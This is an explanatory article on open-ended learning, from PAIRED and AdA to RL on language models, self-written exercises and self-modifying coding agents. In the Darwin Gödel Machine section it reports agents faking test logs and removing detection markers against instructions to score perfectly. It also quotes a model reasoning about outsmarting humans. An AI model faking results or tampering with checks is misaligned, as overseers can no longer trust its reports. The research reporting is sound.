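| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret | Reward for failure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but possible | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

If a level designer is rewarded only for making the protagonist fail, its best strategy is to wall off the goal, which teaches the protagonist nothing. PAIRED rewards the designer for how much better a second agent, the antagonist, scores than the protagonist, so the designer gets no reward for an impossible level that neither agent can solve.

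Regret also keeps the levels from becoming too hard too soon. Suppose the protagonist fails on both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short maze and 0.6 on the long one, which takes more steps. The designer gets more reward for the short maze, so it tends to propose the easiest level that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist has learned that level, the regret disappears and the designer has to find a harder one.

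Dennis and colleagues tested protagonist agents on human-designed levels they had never seen. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the simpler designer and none for agents trained on random levels. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. PAIRED therefore produced better training levels, although its agents still usually failed the harder maze.

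Regret-based methods may also prefer random tasks to learnable ones, as Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) note in *OMNI*. To reduce noise, PAIRED estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score on a level from the antagonist's best score. Suppose a level gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin, and each agent tries it four times. The antagonist will win at least once about 94% of the time, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The estimated regret therefore averages about 0.44 however long they train, even though the two agents are equally good.

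### XLand and AdA

DeepMind applied similar ideas on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world full of movable objects. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a version in which the system changed the mix of training tasks in response to the agent's behaviour, and each generation of agents learned partly from the best agent of the previous generation. The resulting agents completely failed only a small percentage of the unseen test tasks, and people couldn't do those either.

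The next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), had to work out the rules of each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games to give 25 billion tasks. A game might have a rule that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and other objects appear. The agent often can't see some of the rules, and it gets a reward only while it meets the goal, so it has to experiment.

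Each attempt, or *trial*, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The task then restarts, but the agent remembers what happened. During training, AdA got between one and six trials at each task, so it learned to use the early ones to explore. An archive held the tasks with the highest estimated regret, and a new random task replaced the lowest-ranked one if its estimate was higher. Choosing tasks this way worked much better than choosing them at random.

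Bauer and colleagues then froze AdA's weights and gave it 1,000 unseen tasks. On more than 80% of them, its score improved with more trials, with an especially large gain from the first to the second. In one hand-designed task, AdA tried different combinations of objects, found one that worked, and then became quicker at it. By the eighth trial, after at most about five minutes of play, it scored nearly as well as a version trained further on the test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose at least as steeply as those of human players over the first few trials. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. They could also solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in XLand.

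AdA learns continually only in context, since it forgets everything when it moves to a new task. It also stopped improving after 13 trials. A version trained with up to 24 trials per task and a longer memory could keep adapting for more than 30 minutes.

AdA's saved checkpoints were open-ended for a while to a person trying to predict what it could do next. According to Hughes and colleagues, novelty began to level off after about a month of training because of limits in the task space and the neural network's size. They think that with ten times as much computation, AdA would almost certainly not have counted as open-ended. Bauer and colleagues' own experiments are consistent with this explanation. AdA did better with 25 billion tasks than with 200 million, and larger networks gained more from the difference. But all 25 billion tasks recombine the same kinds of objects and rules, so they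 are less varied than they sound.

### Why interesting tasks are harder to generate

A program can produce endless tasks by changing a number or a colour, but most of them are useless. Filters such as regret or learning progress can remove the many tasks that are far too hard for the agent, but they don't remove tasks that are easy to learn and pointless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that forever rearranges silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is a new task on which the agent can improve, so its learning progress never runs out.

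Zhang and colleagues argue that formulas for what is interesting have repeatedly failed, because agents find ways to score well without doing anything worthwhile. A measure of novelty, for example, can lead to many solutions that differ only on the surface. Their alternative, OMNI, uses a language model to judge what is interesting. People have written a great deal about what they find interesting or boring, and a model trained on that text can imitate their judgement.

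OMNI first gives each task a weight based on how quickly the agent's success rate on it is changing. It then gives a language model a description of the environment and a list of what the agent already does well, and asks which other tasks are interesting. If the model rates a task as boring, OMNI multiplies its weight by 0.001. Suppose "collect seven pieces of wood" has a weight of 0.2 and "make a stone pickaxe" has 0.1. If the model rates only the wood task as boring, its weight falls to 0.0002, and the agent practises making the pickaxe 500 times as often as collecting the wood.

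The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones, so only about 1% of the tasks were worth practising. In Crafter and two other simulated environments, agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and had made the boring ones by repeating the interesting ones with different numbers. The results show that a language model can recognise obvious repetition, but not that it can recognise a valuable task that people have never written about.

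OMNI's agents in Crafter still chose from a fixed list of tasks. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes new tasks and the code for their environments. The archive of past tasks is too long for the model to read in full, so the system gives it a few related ones when it invents a task. The system then retrieves the most similar archived tasks, and the model assesses whether the new one is different enough to be interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* compares this to a scientist who has an idea and then checks the literature, and notes that it is often easier for a model to assess a good solution than to produce one.

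### Generated worlds as training grounds

People programmed the physics and objects of XLand. A *world model* such as Google DeepMind's Genie instead generates each new view from what has happened so far and what the user does. According to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026), the original Genie showed in early 2024 that a model could learn how interactive environments work from video alone, without action labels. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) reports that Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, describes photorealistic worlds that users can create with text and images, then explore and change in real time.

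Training agents is one of the stated purposes of this research. A world model could in principle remove the limit that POET and AdA reached, because what can happen in its worlds is no longer defined by a few numbers or a list of rules. But to have a task, an agent also needs a goal and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. Hughes and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers could combine world models with learned reward models to produce an open-ended curriculum.

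An agent also needs the world to stay consistent. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a castle that has an extra tower when the visitor returns, and reports that Google acknowledges such drift in objects and visual details. A film-maker might tolerate the extra tower, but an agent learning to fetch a key from another room can fail without doing anything wrong if the key changes or disappears. For an agent with a curiosity bonus, every unpredictable change could act as another noisy television.

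### Agents with nothing to do

In all these systems, researchers still designed the process that generates or selects tasks. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tried leaving that process out. They connected a coding assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated body on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received no task or reward, only a prompt to begin, another to continue whenever it stopped, and a file describing it as curious and easily bored. The island reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there.

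The agents built towers, climbed hills, rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins, and ran experiments. One agent found that the rock produced new cubes when it hit something hard enough, and that blocks flew higher if the agent threw them while jumping. Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. Agents that had spent 30 hours on the island generally did better than newcomers, although nobody had set them these goals before. The experienced agents had stored what they learned in text files instead of weights. When the researchers deleted the notes about a technique, performance fell on the goal that needed it, and when they deleted a false belief, performance rose.

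The agents' behaviour wasn't entirely undirected, since the island is small and the file told them to explore. One agent spent much of its second 15 hours laying out a different pattern on the ground each hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations, always with the same few objects. The agent was still producing something new for an observer interested in the patterns, but one interested in new skills would have seen little more than the same objects being rearranged.

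## How are these methods used to train language models?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning. Like the Atari agents, the model can learn at this stage only from successes it happens to find. Researchers have tried curiosity bonuses, rewards for the model's own confidence, exercises the model writes itself, and agents that rewrite their own software. The methods that have proved most reliable use some outside check, such as running a program to see what it does.

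### Training on checkable answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model gets a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. A program compares the answer with a known solution or, if the answer is code, runs tests on it. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model is the policy and each word it writes is an action, so the model may take thousands of actions before it receives any reward.

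A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores every attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs new ways of reasoning for these problems.

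Training also narrows the model's attempts. Suppose it solves one kind of problem by algebra in 30% of attempts and by geometry in 5%. Algebra earns a reward six times as often, so training strengthens it more, and geometry may disappear even if a later problem needs it. Researchers track this narrowing by measuring the *entropy* of the model's word choices, which falls as the choices become more predictable. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) links the loss of exploration to scores that stop rising or fall, and adds an entropy term to training to encourage exploration.

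### Curiosity bonuses for reasoning

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried visit counts. Their program turned each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts barely distinguished them. They then used the model's surprise at its own response. For a response of T words, the bonus is

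B = −(1/T) Σ log π(word | problem and earlier words)

where π is the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. If that was 0.9 every time, B is about 0.11, and if it was 0.5, B is about 0.69. On its own, this would reward gibberish, so they capped it:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, αB)

Here r is the ordinary reward, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω and α are both 1, and κ is 2.

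| Answer | Familiar reasoning (B = 0.1) | Unusual reasoning (B = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | −0.9 | −0.6 |

The reward is highest for an unusual correct answer and lowest for a confident mistake. A second bonus applies to algorithms that also train a network to predict the reward. Dai and colleagues gave this network several outputs, trained each on a different sample of the data, and used their disagreement as the bonus, much as earlier curiosity methods used disagreement between forward models.

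They tested both bonuses on a model with 4 billion parameters, using four sets of maths problems. The first bonus raised the average score from 48.2% to 50.6%. The second, used with a different learning algorithm, raised it from 46.5% to 48.6%. The gain was larger on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, when the model had 16 tries at each problem. The share it solved at least once rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, but the test has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of about two. When the weight ω stayed constant, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly.

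*First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that resembles Go-Explore. It finds the points in a chain of reasoning where the model was most uncertain and starts new attempts from there. Returning to a point is easy for a language model, which only has to reread the text up to it. The paper reports more stable training and a higher proportion of fully correct attempts.

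### Does the training add abilities or sharpen them?

Better exploration matters more if reinforcement learning can teach a model something new, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their *base models*, the versions before reinforcement learning. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The following invented example has two problems:

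| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 attempt | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Trained, 1 attempt | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Base, 256 attempts | almost 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Trained, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem but worse with many attempts, in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

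The base models could have reached some answers by luck, so the team read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved in one benchmark. The base model had solved 25 of these, and its reasoning was sound in at least one attempt for 24 of them. *Distillation*, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, did raise the success rate, however many attempts the model was allowed.

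*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion. In its experiments, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including some from a benchmark outside the training data, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, so the narrowing seems avoidable. The evidence for new abilities is weaker. A base model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve some of these problems, though very rarely.

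The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple steps the model can already do, and that these combine into solutions it could not produce before. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, like the agent at the 20-choice door. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the whole solution about 12% of the time. A user would see this as a new ability, even though training only improved the existing steps.

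*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' outputs but not how they internally represent arithmetic errors, which supports the sharpening view. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a middle position, in which training sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the limit of its ability. That position fits most of these results. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

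### Rewards without outside answers

Programs cannot check the answers to most questions people ask. One substitute is to have the model answer the same question many times and train it as if the most common answer were correct. Another is to reward the model for *confidence*, meaning for assigning high probability to its own words.

Agreement between a model's answers can help identify the correct one. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts will be right 73% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 27% of the time, and training will reinforce the mistake. The model could also reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. This is the reverse of the noisy television problem, because a reward for certainty favours the answers that are easiest to be certain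 about.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward for agreement at first improved maths performance about as much as training on the real answers. With longer training, the models learned to maximise agreement instead of correctness, and their performance suddenly collapsed. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a similar pattern for rewards based on a model's confidence, where scores rose early and then fell below their level before this training.

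Confidence can become a poor guide to correctness even when the reward comes from real answers. Early in ordinary training, Dai and colleagues' model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this gap gradually vanished. Adding a curiosity bonus that rewards low confidence preserved the gap. So rewards for high confidence and rewards for low confidence can both raise scores for a while, but Dai and colleagues kept the real answers as the main reward and capped the bonus.

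### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own exercises

A model can also write its own questions, provided that something else supplies the answers. In the system that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Absolute Zero*, one model both proposes and solves programming exercises, and a Python interpreter runs the programs to find the correct answers. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 1, so that 3 gives 7. The model can turn this into three kinds of exercise:

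- *Deduction*: given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- *Abduction*: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- *Induction*: given a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different results when run twice. The last rule excludes random outcomes, such as coin flips, which have distracted many curious agents.

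The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s:

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.25 for an exercise that the model solves six times, 0.875 for one that it solves once, and zero for one that it always or never solves. Almost impossible exercises have a low average reward because they usually produce eight failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%. Like the regret in PAIRED, this reward encourages the proposer to choose tasks that are hard but possible, and it doesn't require a second agent.

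After this training, the average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights on maths and programming tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. Most of the gain was in maths, where the score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although all the exercises were about code. Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Llama 3.1, a different base model, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written maths problems.

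The "zero" in the name refers only to the reinforcement learning, since the base models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer for exercises without training it, the average score fell by only 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer earlier exercises and asking for something different. Variety and reliable answers may therefore explain more of the gain than learning what to propose. The tests allowed only one answer per question, so they don't show whether the model gained new abilities or got better at using those it already had.

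The Llama model sometimes produced worrying reasoning. In one example, which Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment", it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The passage doesn't show that the model would act on such an aim, but nobody had asked for it. The researchers conclude that a system that writes its own exercises still needs human oversight.

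*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea beyond code by using two copies of a model, a "challenger" that writes questions and a "solver" that answers them. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver's answers agree about half the time. A model with 4 billion weights gained about 6.5 points on maths tests. But without an interpreter to check answers, the system had to treat the solver's most common answer as correct. As the questions became harder, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

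### Voyager: learning without changing the weights

A language-model agent can also improve without changes to its model's weights. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, played Minecraft using OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's situation, wrote a program to carry it out, and revised the program in response to errors. When GPT-4, prompted separately, judged the task complete, Voyager stored the program in a library for later programs to use. The agent collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier methods.

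The island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied also relied on written notes. Twelve of the thirteen agents recorded how to combine a jump with a movement, and the one that did not record this never got onto a raised platform.

Voyager added to its skill library but couldn't change the procedure that built it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this as a limit on what such agents can explore.

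### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system changes a coding agent's *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and other software around a frozen language model. It starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

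1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Analyse the parent's test results and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add this feature to its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and archive it if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. The changes also helped a newer language model, which scored 59.5% on SWE-bench with the scaffold evolved there and 19.0% with the starting scaffold.

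Stepping stones mattered here, as they did in POET. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Agents improved less without an archive, or when the original agent made all the changes.

Some of the agents cheated. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent carried on as though its changes worked.

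The researchers tried to stop agents from inventing test results by rewarding them for not doing so. The scoring program used special markers to detect invented results. In many cases the agents found real solutions, but in some they removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one got a perfect score this way. The researchers caught this reward hacking because the archive recorded every change to the code. More testing alone would not have helped, since the agent had tampered with the test.

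### Self-modifying agents in late 2026

An agent's current score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. If one agent scores 50% and its descendants average 45%, while another scores 40% and its descendants average 55%, the second is the better parent. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses descendants' results to decide which agents to develop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task.

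The original system also had a fixed procedure for proposing changes. That matters less in programming, where an agent that gets better at its tasks should also get better at editing itself. Learning to write better poetry would not help an agent edit itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore made the improvement procedure part of the code that an agent can rewrite. Their agents added a lasting memory and a record of past performance. Improvement procedures that evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped to produce better agents for grading maths solutions. The language models stayed frozen, and the rules for choosing which agents to modify stayed fixed in the main experiments. The researchers say they have not yet shown that the improvement speeds itself up.

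These systems spend much of their time testing new agents. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system designed to avoid those tests. ELITE makes several separate changes to the same parent agent, inspects the code, and combines compatible changes into one new agent. Automatic checks confirm only that the result runs properly. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the starting agent scored 60.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine improved this to 88.3%, the Darwin Gödel Machine to 86.7% and ELITE to 85.6%. The three final scores differ by less than two tasks. ELITE took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its performance collapsed when the researchers removed the automatic checks.

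A frozen model might still limit what a better scaffold can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) finds that gains from coding agents level off, both on a benchmark and in commercial use. But human programmers' gains levelled off in the same way before AI tools existed, so the pattern doesn't show that the model is the cause. The paper proposes testing this directly by keeping the model fixed and varying only the scaffold.

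## Why do some researchers expect this to go beyond scaling?

When a frozen model limits what a better scaffold can do, the usual remedy is to train a larger model. *Scaling* means using the same training method with more computation and more human-produced data. Some researchers think scaling won't produce superhuman intelligence. They argue that human data is running out, that a superhuman system has to keep discovering things, and that no training run can prepare an agent for everything it might encounter. In 2026, investors put about $1.75 billion into two companies pursuing alternatives. The evidence so far favours learning from experience when a program can check the results, but the most capable systems that learn this way began with human data.

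### The era of experience

David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A strong model improves only with high-quality data, and developers have used most of what people have produced, or soon will.
2. Imitating people can make a model competent at what they already know, but human data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.
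3. An agent can produce new data by acting and observing the results, and this data improves as the agent does.
4. Large further gains will therefore come mainly from experience.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by interacting with software that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

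Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. Developers often train language models on people's opinions of answers that nobody has acted on yet. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy whose value its raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of the model's actions. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it tastes good. If a user asks a health assistant to improve their fitness, a neural network could combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. Whether such rewards can be made safe is a separate problem.

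These agents would also learn over months or years. A chatbot usually carries little from one conversation to the next, and it tries to answer the current question. An assistant that tracked someone's sleep for a year could try something that helps only later and find out whether it worked.

The first premise is partly a forecast. The paper says that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing". In a talk that September, Sutton said more cautiously that we are "gradually starting to reach the limits of human data" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI is entering its 'era of experience'*, 2025). Even if the supply of human data stops growing, better algorithms might still learn more from the same text.

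A model can outperform the people it imitates, which weakens the second premise. If people are usually right and make independent mistakes, a model that gives their most common answer will be right more often than a typical person. A model might also apply a method from one field to a problem in another, when both are in its data but nobody has combined them. Silver and Sutton allow for some of this, since they claim only that imitation "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics.

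The third premise depends on how quickly the world responds. A program can check millions of proofs, but a drug trial can take years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials can't be rushed, and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement. This delay also helps explain why their best examples come from games, mathematics and programming.

### Why not generate more human-like data?

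AI companies already supplement human data with *synthetic data*, which programs generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. Javed objects that people still have to decide which synthetic data is useful. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, engineers would have to work out a good deal about the problem before they could generate suitable data. A drone that learned from its own flights could start learning without that work.

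The interviewer replied that some self-driving car companies successfully train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had probably compared the simulation with real driving many times and corrected it. He isn't against simulators, but wants agents to learn their own so they can correct errors without waiting for a person to notice them.

The distinction between synthetic data and experience isn't sharp. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs were also generated by a program. In Absolute Zero, a language model wrote its own programming exercises and an interpreter supplied the answers. In both systems, as with the drone, something outside the model checks each attempt, and the attempts change as the model improves. The objection is therefore strongest against a generator that never changes, which Silver and Sutton expect a stronger agent to outgrow quickly.

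### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed's deeper reason for rejecting synthetic data is the *big world hypothesis*. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarised it for a talk by Javed: for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy. Sutton argues that this must be true because the world contains many other agents, each with its own mind. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world it is in, so the agent should keep learning as it moves.

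Suppose a delivery robot works in a city with 100 districts of 100 streets each, and its memory can hold 100 streets. It spends 30 days in each district before moving on. If the robot stops learning before it starts work, it will know on average only 1% of the streets around it, whichever ones it has memorised. If it keeps learning, and needs one day to learn a district, it will know its way around on 29 days out of 30, or about 97% of the time.

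A robot with room for all 10,000 streets could learn the whole city and stop, provided the streets never changed. This suggests the hypothesis could fail once agents are large enough. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to rule this out in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its world. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid whose cells turn black or white according to a fixed rule. Patterns of cells can carry out any computation, including an agent's. The agent is then a finite part of an infinite world, so it is always smaller than that world.

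They then propose that the agent should seek *interactivity*, behaviour that grows more complex but stays predictable from the agent's past experience. In their experiments, they measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors. If an agent that keeps learning has an error of 0.2 and a copy that has stopped learning has an error of 0.5, the interactivity is 0.3. This measure resembles the learning-progress rewards of curious agents.

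Under this objective, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But this is partly due to the choice of objective, since an agent that has stopped learning has no advantage over a copy that has also stopped. The result doesn't show that a frozen model would be bad at translating letters or filling in tax returns.

The hypothesis is compatible with building larger models. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two properties for a simulated world in which to test continual learning. Making the agent larger should always help, without diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. In such a world, developers would have good reason both to scale their agents and to let them keep learning.

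In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that methods which improve with more computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. He now sees large language models as an example of both, because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on human text. He expects this dependence to hold them back.

Continual learning may not have to change a model's weights. AdA adapted to new games in context, and the agents on the island wrote notes, all with frozen weights. The delivery robot could do the same by drawing a map of each new district. Sutton objects that the weights of today's assistants never change while people use them. In-context learning does have limits, since AdA eventually stopped improving. But the big world hypothesis implies only that something in the system must keep changing, not necessarily the weights.

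### Does superintelligence have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues start from the definition of artificial superhuman intelligence, a system that can do a wide range of tasks better than any person. They argue that such a system would have to keep finding solutions that are new to people. But if a model has learned everything in a fixed dataset, an observer who can also predict that data will eventually find nothing new in what the model produces. The model may still surprise people for years, because human memory is limited. They conclude that a superhuman system would have to be open-ended, and that training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce one.

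They say "unlikely" because a suitable dataset could exist in principle. If someone built a superhuman system, they could list all the data it had learned from. Collecting that data beforehand is difficult because people seldom fully record how ideas develop, and a published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts that led to it. Hughes and colleagues think it would be faster for a system to imitate the scientific method by proposing ideas, testing them, and learning from the results.

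They also mention two complications. The dataset isn't really fixed, because developers regularly retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' own conversations. A model can also combine ideas in its context in ways that never appeared in its training data. With an outside check on which combinations are valid, this process could be open-ended even if the weights stayed frozen.

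Whether open-endedness is necessary depends on what a superhuman system is for. A program that played Go perfectly would beat everyone, but its policy would never change, so an observer could eventually run out of things to learn from it. A system could also do every existing office job better than people without inventing anything. But a superhuman scientist would have to keep producing new results.

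If people couldn't follow those results, the system would no longer be open-ended for them, but it could still outperform every human scientist. So a superhuman scientist seems to need novelty, while learnability matters because people have to understand the discoveries to use and oversee them.

Open-endedness is not sufficient, since AlphaGo met the definition but can only play Go. Hughes and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's kind of self-play can't by itself lead to discoveries that combine ideas from different fields. The rules of Go also keep the search manageable. In a domain as wide as all of mathematics, an open-ended system might produce obscure theorems forever without finding one that anyone wanted.

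Hughes and colleagues propose combining open-ended methods with large models trained on human data, as OMNI did when it used a language model to pick out interesting tasks. They agree with Silver and Sutton that a fixed dataset isn't enough, but they see human data more as a guide for exploration than as a limit.

### The companies betting on experience

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning without human data. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer of "superlearners". The company will train these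 systems on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in June in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired six more people as "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. The company's money, chips and experienced staff are not evidence that its approach works.

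Without human data, Ineffable has to solve the exploration problem that DQN failed to solve in Montezuma's Revenge. Exploration is unusually easy in Go because one program wins even when both play at random, so they can learn from the very first game. But an agent that writes random symbols will almost never produce an interesting proof, and one that mixes random chemicals will almost never produce a useful drug. A language model avoids much of this difficulty because it has already been trained on many proofs.

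Recursive Superintelligence has raised $650 million for open-ended, automated research. This work is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrote their own software, than to systems that learned Go from scratch. In June, 机器之心's *Anthropic警告的递归AI，田渊栋新公司刚刚走出了「第一步」* (2026) said the company had taken a "first step" towards AI that builds itself.

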